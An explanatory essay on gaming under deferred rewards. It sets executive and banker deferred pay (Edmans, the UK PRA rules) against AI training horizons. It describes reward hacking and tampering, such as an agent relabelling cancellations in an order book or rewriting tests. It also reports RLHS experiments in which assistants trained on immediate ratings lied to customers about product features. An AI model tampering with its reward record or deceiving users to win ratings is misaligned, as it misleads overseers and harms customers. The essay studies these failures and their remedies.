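# Why longer horizons stop curbing gaming when the outcome record can be corrupted

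## Horizons, records and two opposite remedies for gaming

When a firm pays a manager or a developer trains an AI system, a principal (the firm or developer) rewards an agent (the manager or AI system) for producing some result. The principal can seldom observe that result, so it bases the reward on a record, such as accounts, test results, sensor readings or customer ratings. Gaming means raising the measured result without raising the real one. To curb it, specialists in pay have proposed making the agent wait longer for its reward, whereas specialists in AI have proposed the opposite, training the agent to look less far ahead.

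Suppose a firm pays a salesperson 5% of the orders she signs each month. In March she signs orders worth $100,000, but $30,000 of that comes from lukewarm customers who signed after she reminded them that they could cancel for free until June. They cancel in May. The firm has paid her $5,000, but 5% of the remaining orders is only $3,500. She didn't lie about March, because the orders did exist at the end of the month, but the measure left out the later cancellations.

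*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) documents comparable behavior among real salespeople at a leading vendor of business software. The vendor used an accelerating commission scheme, so the timing of a deal affected how much the salesperson earned from it. Salespeople agreed to much lower prices in quarters when they stood to gain by closing, and the mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue.

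Paying commissions later can fail to curb gaming if the salesperson controls the record of cancellations. Suppose the firm pays the March commission in July, on the orders that still stand. She then gets $3,500 and earns nothing from the lukewarm customers who cancelled. But if she also keeps the list of cancellations, she can enter the $30,000 in cancelled orders as "delivery postponed" and collect the full $5,000. Under the old scheme she had no reason to alter that list, because cancellations didn't reduce her commission. The delay gives her a reason, as well as the spring and early summer in which to do it.

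### How an AI system learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on a numerical score. In the standard account, which Sutton and Barto give in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and one step later receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training shifts the policy towards actions that bring a higher return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow. Most versions give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the return from step t as

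G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

so a reward k steps ahead counts for γ^(k−1) of what it would count for at once, as teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) explain. With γ at 0 only the next reward matters, and the usual word for such an agent is myopic. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb for values in between: the agent in effect considers about 1/(1−γ) steps. That comes to roughly 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 for γ = 0.9. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight in the first case and about 0.003% in the second.

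Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Sutton and Barto also assume that the calculation of the reward lies outside the agent and "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The theory needs this assumption because the reward defines the task. Whether it holds in a given workplace or training run depends on the facts, and it fails in the case of the salesperson with her list of cancellations.

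### Three things called a horizon

People who recommend a longer or a shorter horizon may mean any of three quantities. Measurement delay is the time between an action and when someone reads the record used to reward it. Optimisation horizon is the AI training setting that determines how many later steps of reward are credited to an action. Task length is the number of steps the agent takes before anyone judges the work.

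Imagine an AI system that handles customers' orders by email. A supervisor scores each message as it goes out, and the firm adds a larger reward, which it attaches to the last message, if the order still stands when it reads the order book. Each of the three quantities can change while the other two stay put:

| | Task length | Measurement delay | Optimisation horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 messages | 1 day after the last message | own score plus the next 9 steps |
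| Later reading | 10 messages | 90 days after the last message | own score plus the next 9 steps |
| Myopic training | 10 messages | 1 day after the last message | own score only |
| Longer job | 40 messages | 1 day after the last message | own score plus the next 9 steps |

The later reading catches more cancellations without changing the training procedure. Myopic training catches no more than before, but the first nine messages no longer get credit from the final reward, so training doesn't favour an opening message whose only use is to set up a trick in the tenth. In the longer job, the system has four times as many chances to do something unexpected, but only its last ten messages get credit from the final reward.

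Outside such simple examples, the three kinds of horizon often change together. A manager whose firm holds back a bonus for three years usually goes on working there, so the delay also adds steps, and some of those steps may affect the accounts that will decide the bonus. An email system that its owners switch off for the 90 days has the delay without the extra steps. Evidence about one kind of horizon therefore does not automatically apply to another. Research on deferred bonuses mostly concerns delay while the agent keeps working, whereas a test that gives a language model a longer assignment concerns task length. In one of the cleaner experiments on the optimisation horizon, *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) kept a small simulated grid and its rewards fixed and varied how far ahead the agent optimised. Applying their result to a bank that pays its traders later would require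 an argument connecting the two.

The literature on AI agents uses "horizon" more loosely still. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of some 1,500 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it requires, which is a measure of task length. They distinguish this from how much text a model can attend to at once, whether a system remembers anything between sessions, and the "time horizon" used in recent capability measurements. That last term refers to the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a fixed success rate. A system's time horizon can double without any change in how its developers reward it.

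Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. Training from human ratings commonly treats an entire answer, hundreds of words long, as a single action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers usually set γ to 1 in this case, so that every fragment of the answer counts equally. This is nominally the most far-sighted setting possible, but the calculation includes nothing after the end of the answer. In long tasks, a developer may credit every action with the final reward and still teach the system little about the early ones, because, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out, a single number at the end does not show which of many decisions mattered. The nominal optimisation horizon is therefore an upper limit on how far ahead training gives a system reason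 to scheme, and the real incentive may fall well short of it. The horizon does not limit what the system can do, since Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained myopically can still behave in ways that work over many steps.

### Exploiting the measure and tampering with the record

When the salesperson signed up lukewarm customers, the record was accurate but the measure was incomplete. Relabelling their cancellations made the record itself false. This second trick is tampering, a form of gaming in which the agent changes the record or the process that produces it.

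The same pair occurs in AI systems. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of researchers' anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describe a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise visible clutter, which could lead it to push things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. A camera in the room would then correctly show a clear floor. If the robot covered the camera, the image would no longer show the floor. One workable test is whether the record is still accurate about what it is supposed to measure. This test will not settle every case, and Dharna and colleagues describe their own categories, which include gaming a training signal and breaking the constraints of the environment, as somewhat overlapping.

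Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into a score, from tampering with the information that the rule receives. A salesperson who altered the commission formula in the payroll system would be tampering with the rule, while one who made a false entry in the order book would be tampering with the information. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, lists the forms that tampering takes in systems that use software tools: rewriting the tests that will judge a program, exploiting logs, and altering what a camera or another observation channel picks up.

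Researchers differ on whether tampering counts as gaming. Everitt and colleagues use "gaming" only for exploiting a reward function that the agent leaves intact. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming, a near-synonym of reward hacking. The broader definition is more useful for comparing AI systems with employees, because either of the salesperson's tricks gets her the same undeserved $1,500 and her employer would like to prevent both.

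The distinction matters most for the choice of remedy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that a better measure can in principle stop an agent from exploiting a faulty one, whereas tampering may call for stronger protection of the software, the hardware and the human feedback behind the reward. Waiting for the outcome improves the measure by including what an early reading left out, such as the May cancellations, but it does not protect the list on which somebody enters them.

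### Lengthening the horizon, or shortening it

Designers of pay contracts lengthen the delay before results are measured. After the financial crisis that began in 2007, the Financial Stability Forum, an international body of financial authorities, blamed bonuses tied to short-term profit for some of the risks that banks had taken. In its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Forum asked firms to match the timing of pay to the time over which risks play out. A firm can hold part or all of a year's bonus in something like an escrow account and reverse it if the positions behind it turn out badly. The Forum's successor, the Financial Stability Board, still presents the principles as its standard in *Compensation Practices*.

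Shops apply the idea on a small scale when they take back commission on goods that customers return. According to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide, *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, the retailer Neiman Marcus held its sales staff collectively responsible for returns that it could not trace to one salesperson. Employees' lawyers read the resulting case, *Hudgins v. Neiman Marcus*, as a general bar on taking back commission where the employee was not at fault, while employers' lawyers read it as a ruling about untraceable returns only. Under either reading, the dispute shows that a late outcome can discipline a salesperson only if the record connects it to her.

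Some AI researchers instead shorten the optimisation horizon. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim to prevent what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which the undeserved return requires at least two steps and no single step is sufficient. For example, the email system might first obtain permission to edit the order book and later relabel the cancellations. The permission brings no reward by itself, but ordinary training can still reinforce the request for it, because the later reward flows back to the earlier step. They propose myopic training, which credits each action only with its immediate reward, together with an approval reward, in which an overseer's forecast of the action's usefulness replaces the observed outcome. The request for permission would then have to look worthwhile to the overseer to be reinforced.

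The bank regulator distrusts rewards given before the outcome is known, while these researchers distrust those that depend on it. AI researchers also disagree among themselves. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge an AI's action, whereas Farquhar and colleagues argue that a forecast would be a safer basis for judging future systems far more capable than people.

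The two remedies may be reconcilable if each suits a different kind of record. A record is locked if the agent cannot alter bad news once someone has entered it, and open if the agent can still alter it until the reward arrives. With a locked record, a later reading brings the measure closer to the truth, so the agent gains less from gaming. With an open record, waiting gives the agent more time and more steps in which to alter it, and a reason to falsify the late entries. If so, who can write to the record between the action and the reward matters more to a principal than the length of the wait.

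This claim still needs testing, and it may not be the whole story. Even honest records may not be enough. The Financial Stability Forum observed that some risky positions rarely go wrong but lose a great deal when they do, so pay based purely on outcomes would still tempt an employee who expects to leave soon. A principal also can't always tell which kind of record it has. The Forum warned that self-interested employees may try to sway the measurement of risk, and that when complex products have no market price, the people who run the business may influence the models used to value them. A bank that defers a bonus against such a valuation could be relying on an open record while believing it to be locked. A longer wait can also help expose tampering, since an auditor has the same extra months to compare the list of cancellations with the warehouse's deliveries. How much an open record undoes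 the benefit of waiting therefore depends on whether the agent's chances of altering it grow faster than the principal's chances of finding out.

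## How deferred pay curbs gaming when later results are honest

Deferred pay works most simply against gaming that raises this year's results by lowering later ones. Suppose a manager's business sells $100 million of goods a year. In December she persuades customers to accept January's deliveries early, which moves $10 million of next year's revenue into this year. The accounts then show $110 million this year and $90 million next year. A bonus of 1% of this year's revenue rises from $1 million to $1.1 million, but a bonus of 1% of the two-year total stays at $2 million. If she had to give $1 million in discounts to bring the orders forward, the total would drop to $199 million and her two-year bonus would fall by $10,000.

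A firm that pays 1% every year has the same protection as long as the manager stays and every dollar of revenue adds the same amount to her bonus, since next year's bonus will be $100,000 smaller. But she may resign in January and never receive the smaller bonus. Or the bonus may have a floor of zero. Suppose the firm pays 10% of any revenue above a target of $100 million. Moving the deliveries then earns her $1 million this year, and she loses nothing next year when revenue falls $10 million short of the target. Under a two-year target of $200 million, that shortfall would offset this year's extra revenue.

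Deferred pay curbs gaming only if later results can change the amount. If the firm calculates the bonus from this year's revenue and pays it three years later, the manager still gets $1.1 million. A firm can tie the amount to later results by basing pay on a total over several years, by cutting the unpaid part of a bonus when bad news arrives, or by paying in shares that the manager cannot sell yet.

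Deferred pay also works only if the second year's figure is honest. If the manager can falsely report $100 million for that year, the two-year total is $210 million and she collects the extra $100,000. She could also hide the shortfall without a false entry by pulling $10 million from the third year into the second, but this moves the shortfall to the third year, and a three-year total would include it. So the firm needs to measure revenue over a period long enough to include the shortfall, and someone other than the manager must record the final figure.

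### A pay account that outlasts the job

Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Incentive Accounts*, built a contract on this principle. In their model a chief executive works for a number of years and then retires. Each year the firm sees its return, most naturally the return on its shares, but cannot see how much of that came from effort, luck or manipulation. If the executive shifts an amount m into year t, and the cost surfaces i years later, the firm observes

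r(t) = R(t) + m − λ(m)

r(t+i) = R(t+i) − m

where R is the return without manipulation and λ(m) is the waste that the shift causes, such as the discounts above. The executive chooses the lag i, up to some maximum. Manipulation here covers more than accounting. An executive who scraps a promising investment, or lends to risky borrowers whose defaults lie years ahead, also lifts today's return at the expense of a later one.

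A simplified version shows what the contract has to do. Leave risk aside and let the manager keep a share b(1) of the first year's result and b(2) of the second year's. Shifting m gains her b(1) × (m − λ(m)) now and costs her b(2) × m next year, which feels like δ × b(2) × m today if she values next year's dollar at δ. In the model the waste on a very small shift is close to zero, so the firm can rule out small shifts only if

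b(2) ≥ b(1)/δ

Suppose the manager needs $1.10 next year to make up for $1 today. If her share is 1% in both years, moving $10 million from next year to this year gains her $100,000 now and costs her the equivalent of about $91,000, so she comes out ahead. If her share is 1.1% in the second year, she loses $110,000 later and breaks even. Edmans and colleagues also conclude that a risk-averse executive's pay must become more sensitive to results over time, because the gain from manipulation comes immediately and the cost comes later.

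In their design, the firm puts the executive's expected pay into an account of shares and cash. The firm keeps the fraction in shares from falling below a set level, so that the executive always has a reason to work. If an account of $10 million holds 60% in shares and the share price halves, shares make up only $3 million of the remaining $7 million, and the firm uses $1.2 million of the cash to buy more shares and restore the 60%. The executive may withdraw only a fraction of the account each year, and can empty it only some years after leaving, once the effects of any manipulation have had time to reverse.

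Withdrawal dates depend on the calendar rather than performance, so an executive can't bring them forward by raising the share price. Many firms instead release shares when the company hits a target. An executive could then push the price up, trigger the release and sell before the price falls back.

In the model by Edmans and colleagues, the executive has a good deal of room to cheat, but only by choosing when the reversal arrives, within the maximum lag. He cannot cancel it. He can cover one shortfall by creating a later one, but not indefinitely, because he takes no action after retirement and his pay still depends on the returns that follow. The contract may also draw on every return since the start, and he in effect cannot alter that record. If he could falsify the later accounts, he would have the same reason to do so as the salesperson has to falsify her list of cancellations.

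### The last years in office

Keeping a deferred-pay account open after an executive retires is expensive, because the executive then bears the risk of a successor's decisions. Firms therefore have a reason to close the account earlier, and gaming becomes profitable around the time it closes.

A manager whose bonus is 1% of revenue over five years, and who leaves when they end, gains nothing by moving revenue from the second year into the first. But she earns an extra $100,000 by moving $10 million from the sixth year into the fifth. The problem grows with the lag between an action and its cost. If cutting the training budget raises profit now and lowers it three years later, a five-year total includes the later loss only for cuts made in the first two years, because the cost of a cut in the third year falls in the sixth. Keeping part of her pay at stake for three years after she leaves would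 cover her whole tenure.

Edmans and colleagues assume that the firm wants to prevent all manipulation, because the damage to a large firm would far exceed anything it could save on one executive's pay by allowing some. A firm that finds it too expensive to prevent all gaming will tolerate some, and should expect most of it near the end of the manager's tenure, when the fewest later results can still reduce her pay.

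### What the principal learns by waiting

Some bad decisions cause losses at an unpredictable time, or never. A loan officer who skips credit checks may get lucky and have every borrower repay. Deferring the officer's pay still helps the bank, because defaults accumulate faster among careless loans than among careful ones.

Suppose a loan officer loses a fixed bonus if a loan defaults before the bonus is paid. A loan she has checked properly has a 2% chance of default each year, and an unchecked loan has a 10% chance. The difference between the two loans' chances of defaulting before payday is the share of her bonus she loses, on average, by skipping the check. The last column discounts that loss to today's money for an officer who needs 10% more for each year she waits.

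| Wait before payment | Checked loan has defaulted | Unchecked loan has defaulted | Gap | Gap in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 10.0% | 8.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 3 years | 5.9% | 27.1% | 21.2 points | 15.9 points |
| 4 years | 7.8% | 34.4% | 26.6 points | 18.2 points |
| 6 years | 11.4% | 46.9% | 35.4 points | 20.0 points |
| 10 years | 18.3% | 65.1% | 46.8 points | 18.1 points |

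If skipping the checks saves the officer effort that she values at $10,000, a bonus paid after one year must be at least $137,500 to deter her. If the bonus is paid after four years, about $55,000 is enough. Even with an honest record, the benefit of a longer wait peaks at six or seven years. The bank goes on learning after that, but the officer values the bonus less the longer she has to wait for it. A careful officer's chance of losing her bonus to bad luck also rises, from 2% after one year to 18% after ten, and she will want more pay to make up for that.

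The bank never knows less by waiting, as long as it keeps what it learned earlier. In the fourth year it has everything it had in the first, plus three more years of repayments, which it can ignore if they add no information. But if the officer can refinance a failing loan and delete the missed payments from the file, the bank may know less in the fourth year than it did in the first.

### Evidence from chief executives' pay

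Two studies of American executives test whether the timing of pay changes what managers do. In *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2012) measured how long executives wait for the average dollar of their pay. They multiplied each component's share of total pay by the years until it vests (becomes the executive's to keep), then added the results. A chief executive who gets 70% in salary and cash bonus and 30% in shares that vest after three years has a pay duration of 0.9 years.

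From 2006 to 2009, pay duration averaged 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for all executives in the sample. Grants of shares and options mostly took three to five years to vest in full, but salary and bonus pulled the average down. Firms in finance and trading, which critics blamed for short-term pay before the financial crisis, ranked 11th of 48 industries for duration, although that ranking is based on only ten yearly observations of chief executives.

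Gopalan and colleagues then compared pay duration with abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash, such as a sale the firm has booked but not collected. Every business has some, so researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much a firm's ordinary activity explains. They treat the rest, the abnormal part, as a sign that managers have moved profit between years. Firms whose chief executives had shorter pay duration reported higher abnormal accruals. The link held only for accruals that raised profit, as one would expect if executives with short horizons were pulling earnings forward. It was stronger in small firms, young firms and firms whose shares trade thinly, where outsiders find it harder to spot manipulated figures. Chief executives with shorter pay duration were also more likely to manage their accounts and spending to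 avoid reporting a loss.

These findings are observational, so the link could have other causes. A risky business may have erratic accruals and also pay its executives sooner, to spare them some of the risk. An executive with influence over the board might also arrange to be paid early in years when the accounts will look good. To address both possibilities, Gopalan and colleagues predicted each firm's pay duration from two outside influences: the typical pay duration of chief executives in the same city, and the part of the firm's share return that followed the general market. The estimated effect was larger with this method. That supports a causal reading only if neither influence affects accruals in another way, but firms in the same city may well share auditors, directors and a local economy, all of which could affect accruals.

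Abnormal accruals are a limited measure of manipulation because they come from the firm's own accounts. If executives with long pay duration manipulated just as much, but in ways that left accruals looking normal, the study would still record an improvement.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2014), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, studied spending on research and development. Research lowers profit now and may raise it years later, so an executive who is about to sell shares has a reason to cut it. On this view, the strength of that reason depends on how much of the executive's stock can soon be sold, which total holdings don't show. If two chief executives each hold $20 million in shares, but one has $2 million vesting this year and the other has $8 million, a 1% rise in this year's price adds $20,000 to what the first can cash in and $80,000 to what the second can.

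The study's main advantage is that boards had mostly set the amount vesting in a given year several years earlier, when they made the grants. Current business conditions are therefore less likely to explain both the vesting and the slower growth in research spending. With controls for investment opportunities, other pay and lasting differences between firms, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of vesting equity was associated with a 0.11 percentage point fall in the growth of research spending relative to assets. That was 37% of average growth, but only 2% of the average ratio of research spending to assets, or about $1 million a year per firm.

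Boards might, however, have timed the shares to vest when they expected good projects to run out. They would have had to foresee this years ahead, and Edmans, Fang and Lewellen note that more than half of the options granted between 1997 and 2008 vested in equal steps rather than on one chosen date. They also found that chief executives with more vesting equity were more likely to meet analysts' profit forecasts or beat them narrowly, but no more likely to beat them by a wide margin. Executives adjusting profit just enough to meet the forecast would produce that pattern, but a shortage of good projects would not obviously do so. Share prices rose less when these executives beat a forecast than when others did, so investors seem to have allowed for such adjustments. It is still unclear how many of the research cuts destroyed value, since some of the research may not have been worth funding.

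The vesting study implies that a single vesting date can concentrate the temptation to lift the share price in one year. Shares that vest in four years give an executive little reason to lift this year's price, but in the fourth year they become short-term pay. Vesting in small yearly portions spreads the temptation out, as the incentive account does.

Both studies fit the prediction that managers game less when less of their pay depends on the near term. They provide less evidence on how much pay to defer. Gopalan and colleagues also model why firms keep some pay short-term. In their model, an executive who gets everything years later may turn down good but risky projects because too much of her wealth depends on them. Consistent with this, riskier firms in their sample paid executives sooner, while larger firms and those that spent more on research paid them later.

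### How long bankers must wait

Regulators set a minimum deferral period for bankers' pay. British rules cover "material risk takers", employees whose work can significantly affect the risks a bank runs. In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set the minimum at four years for all of them under *PS21/25* (2025). The most senior and best-paid managers had previously waited seven years, and the Authority had at first proposed five. The Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) describes the cut as "from eight to four years" because it also counts the period of up to a year in which senior managers could not sell shares they had received.

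Senior managers can also now receive the first deferred instalment after one year instead of three. Banks must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. Previously, the 60% rate applied to the whole of a very large bonus.

Together, these changes can reduce how much of a senior manager's £1 million bonus a bank can cancel if it discovers a bad decision just after the third anniversary. Under the old minimum, the bank held back £600,000. If it paid this in equal parts from the third anniversary to the seventh, £480,000 was still unpaid at that point. Under the new minimum, the bank holds back £468,000 and can pay £117,000 on each of the first four anniversaries, leaving £117,000 unpaid, about a quarter of the earlier amount. The bank needs a clawback to recover money it has already paid.

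The Prudential Regulation Authority defends its four-year minimum with its own analysis of how long bad outcomes take to surface. Of the adverse outcomes of risk-taking in recent years, 70% came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. The regulator therefore refused one respondent's request for a three-year minimum. The same figures give less support to the new payment schedule, because more than half of the outcomes came to light after three years, when a bank following the minimum has already paid out most of the bonus. The analysis also covers only outcomes that somebody discovered. It leaves out losses that traders hid successfully, so the true share that takes longer than four years is probably higher.

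The regulators accept that a shorter deferral period lets more problems emerge after the last payment, but they think other rules make up for it. They expect a bank to freeze payments to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut in pay. A bank may also reduce a banker's later bonuses for an earlier failure, though this works only if the banker still has a bonus to reduce. Banks can also set periods longer than the minimum.

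Their other reasons concern competition. Shorter deferral brings Britain's rules closer to those of most other countries that have them, and should help banks in Britain recruit. The regulators also hope that banks will shift pay from salaries back into bonuses, which a bank can cut when results are poor. A long wait makes a bonus worth less to the person who earns it, so a strict deferral rule can lead banks to offer more salary instead, which isn't deferred.

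Banks could apply the shorter periods at once, including to bonuses already awarded but not yet paid, so some bankers who made decisions expecting to wait seven years can collect sooner. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked*, the new rules became mandatory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year.

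The European Union had earlier moved in the opposite direction. Its 2019 revision of the banking directive raised the minimum deferral period from three years to four, and set five for senior management, as Clifford Chance's *Remuneration Aspects of CRD V* (2019) explains. The minimum wait for a senior manager at an EU bank is therefore one year longer than for a counterpart in London. The European Commission says in *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) that it is assessing changes to the pay rules to help banks compete for skilled staff, reduce complexity and correct unintended effects on how banks structure pay, without encouraging excessive risk. It plans to present its banking proposals in the first quarter of 2027.

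## Rating an AI's advice after the outcome is known

Companies that train chatbots mostly ask for a rating as soon as a conversation ends, before anyone has acted on the advice, whereas a bank that defers a bonus can wait years to see whether borrowers repay. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that immediate ratings can train a shopping assistant to lie about products. Customers did much better when the assistant was trained on ratings given after raters saw a simulation of how the purchase turned out.

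Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, raters compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred. In RLHS, raters learn what the advice led to before they compare the answers.

### Why an immediate rating rewards false hope

In one test conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Only the assistant could see the specifications of the three models. Options A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't include a resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K, and the customer chose it.

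A customer who rates the assistant at this point has good reason to be pleased, because she thinks she has saved $428. An honest assistant would have sent her to C, and she would have bought a more expensive television and perhaps been a little less pleased. Her rating depends on her forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant supplied most of the information behind that forecast. Training then reinforces whatever raised the rating, whether or not it was true. Liang and colleagues use the term "positive illusion" for the resulting habit of inventing or exaggerating good features and omitting or playing down bad ones.

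They express the problem as a difference between two values. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends (here, whether B has 8K) and z the customer's state of mind. U(s, z) is the benefit she can expect from then on, given what someone in that state of mind will buy. If there are only a few possible states of the world, the two values are

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × U(s, z)

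where each sum runs over the possible states. In the foresight value, b is the customer's own belief about the world. In the hindsight value, P is a simulator's estimate, based on information w that leaves out the conversation. The customer's state of mind affects U in both formulas, as it should, because good advice works by changing what she buys. In the foresight value it also sets the probabilities, so the assistant can raise that value by changing her beliefs while the television stays the same.

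### An outcome the assistant cannot influence

The example shows how much depends on leaving the conversation out. Liang and colleagues score a purchase at −1 if the product fails the customer's requirement. If it meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Buying nothing scores 0. Suppose that B really has a 30% chance of having 8K:

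| Who estimates the chance | Estimated chance that B has 8K | Expected score for buying B | Expected score for buying C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who believes the false claim | 100% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Accurate simulator | 30% | −0.40 | 0.91 |
| Inaccurate simulator without access to the conversation | 60% | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Simulator that takes the false claim from the conversation | 95% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

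If the assistant admits that B's resolution is unknown, the customer buys C and expects a score of 0.91. If it lies, she buys B and expects 1.00, so the lie gets the higher immediate rating. With an accurate simulator, the honest answer gets the higher rating instead.

The inaccurate simulator doubles the true chance and still ranks C above B. Its estimate would have to exceed 87% for B to rank higher. An error that large would teach the assistant to give bad advice, but nothing the assistant said could make the error larger. If the simulator takes its facts from the conversation, the assistant can cause the error itself, and lying is rewarded again. This is why Liang and colleagues can use the assistant's own model as the simulator, provided its prompt leaves out the conversation.

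This protection is limited because the assistant still influences what the customer buys. Training could therefore teach it to steer customers towards products that the simulator consistently overrates. That would be gaming without tampering, and a more accurate simulator would reduce it.

Liang and colleagues also prove that raters' choices come closer to ideal ones the further ahead they can see. If the reward at each step lies between r(min) and r(max), stopping the simulation after N steps puts the comparison of two assistants off by at most

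γ^(N+1) × (r(max) − r(min)) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9 and a range of 1, the limit is 9 when raters see nothing beyond the conversation, about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. This result supports a longer wait, but it covers only what raters miss by stopping early. It assumes that they see true outcomes up to that point. Fifty steps of falsified outcomes could mislead them as badly as one.

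### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues built three settings where an AI assistant advised customers on shopping, restaurants or online courses. In each conversation, the assistant was given the price and eight features of three options, and the customer had to ask about them. The assistants were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. For each setting, that model also produced 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and the team kept 1,200 examples for testing.

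They trained the assistants in two ways. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) first builds a reward model that predicts which answers raters prefer, then lets the assistant practise against those predictions. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant on the recorded comparisons. The results for Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1, were:

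| Training method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | At once | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | At once | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

True utility is the average purchase score. Only an unsuitable product scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, even though satisfaction was close to its maximum. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose as utility fell. With hindsight feedback both rose, but satisfaction ended well below the level that immediate ratings had produced, so a firm that chose between the assistants on satisfaction alone would pick the worse one.

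The gap between satisfaction and utility was wider under PPO than under DPO. A likely reason is that PPO lets the assistant try new answers during training, so it has more chances to find claims that raters overrate. Training Llama-3-8B to recommend restaurants and courses also raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

To test whether the simulator had to be accurate, Liang and colleagues replaced the large model with Llama-2-7B itself, which simulated outcomes less accurately. Under PPO, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, which fits the argument that an inaccurate simulator can still work. They did not test the opposite case, an accurate simulator that the assistant could influence, so the other half of the argument rests on theory.

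These experiments used an AI rater instead of people. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten shopping scenarios, and in all ten the majority preferred the same store as the AI rater. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and people may be fooled by different things than a language model is.

In another study, 200 people played the customer and shopped with a Llama-3-8B assistant trained by DPO. They rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, and the study used these returns to calculate a regret rate.

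| Assistant's training | First rating (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings hardly differed, so customers could not tell the honest assistant from the dishonest one until they saw what they had bought. These ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the one trained on immediate ratings. Immediate ratings can therefore reflect how useful an honest assistant is, but can stop doing so once training rewards the assistant for raising them. The stakes in the study were low, however. Participants chose from a short menu of questions, read prewritten replies and spent none of their own money.

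Liang and colleagues then ran general tests of honesty and privacy on Llama-3-8B, which had been trained only on shopping. On the TrustLLM tests, its average score for avoiding made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training and slipped to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings. It refused 62% of requests for private information before training, 71% after hindsight training and 58% after training on immediate ratings. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot invented answers, hindsight training raised accuracy only from 57% to 58%, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 50%. The published scores have no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be noise. The drop to 50% is more worrying because it suggests that rewarding sales talk can make a model less reliable at unrelated tasks.

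Hindsight feedback also failed in one documented case. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant claimed that only the $950 one was suitable. The simulated outcome confirmed that its racks were adjustable but included nothing about the cheaper machine, so a rater had no reason to object. The record was accurate but incomplete, and waiting longer would not have added the missing price. Liang and colleagues found that ratings matched utility more closely when raters saw the facts about all three options. Those facts are easy to provide in a simulated shop, but a real customer can seldom get them.

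### When the simulator needs to read the advice

A simulator can ignore a conversation about televisions because the conversation doesn't affect a television's resolution. But other advice changes the facts, so if an AI system recommends an economic policy, nobody can simulate the consequences without knowing what it recommended.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues built a simulator for such questions in *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025). A language model reads the question and the proposed answer, then generates chains of events that might follow over days, months or years. It then describes how these events would affect particular groups, such as small business owners, and the answering model uses the descriptions to revise its answer. On three existing safety tests, the revised answers beat those from other methods more than 70% of the time on average. The method also did over 20% better on a new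 set of 100 questions whose harms were not obvious.

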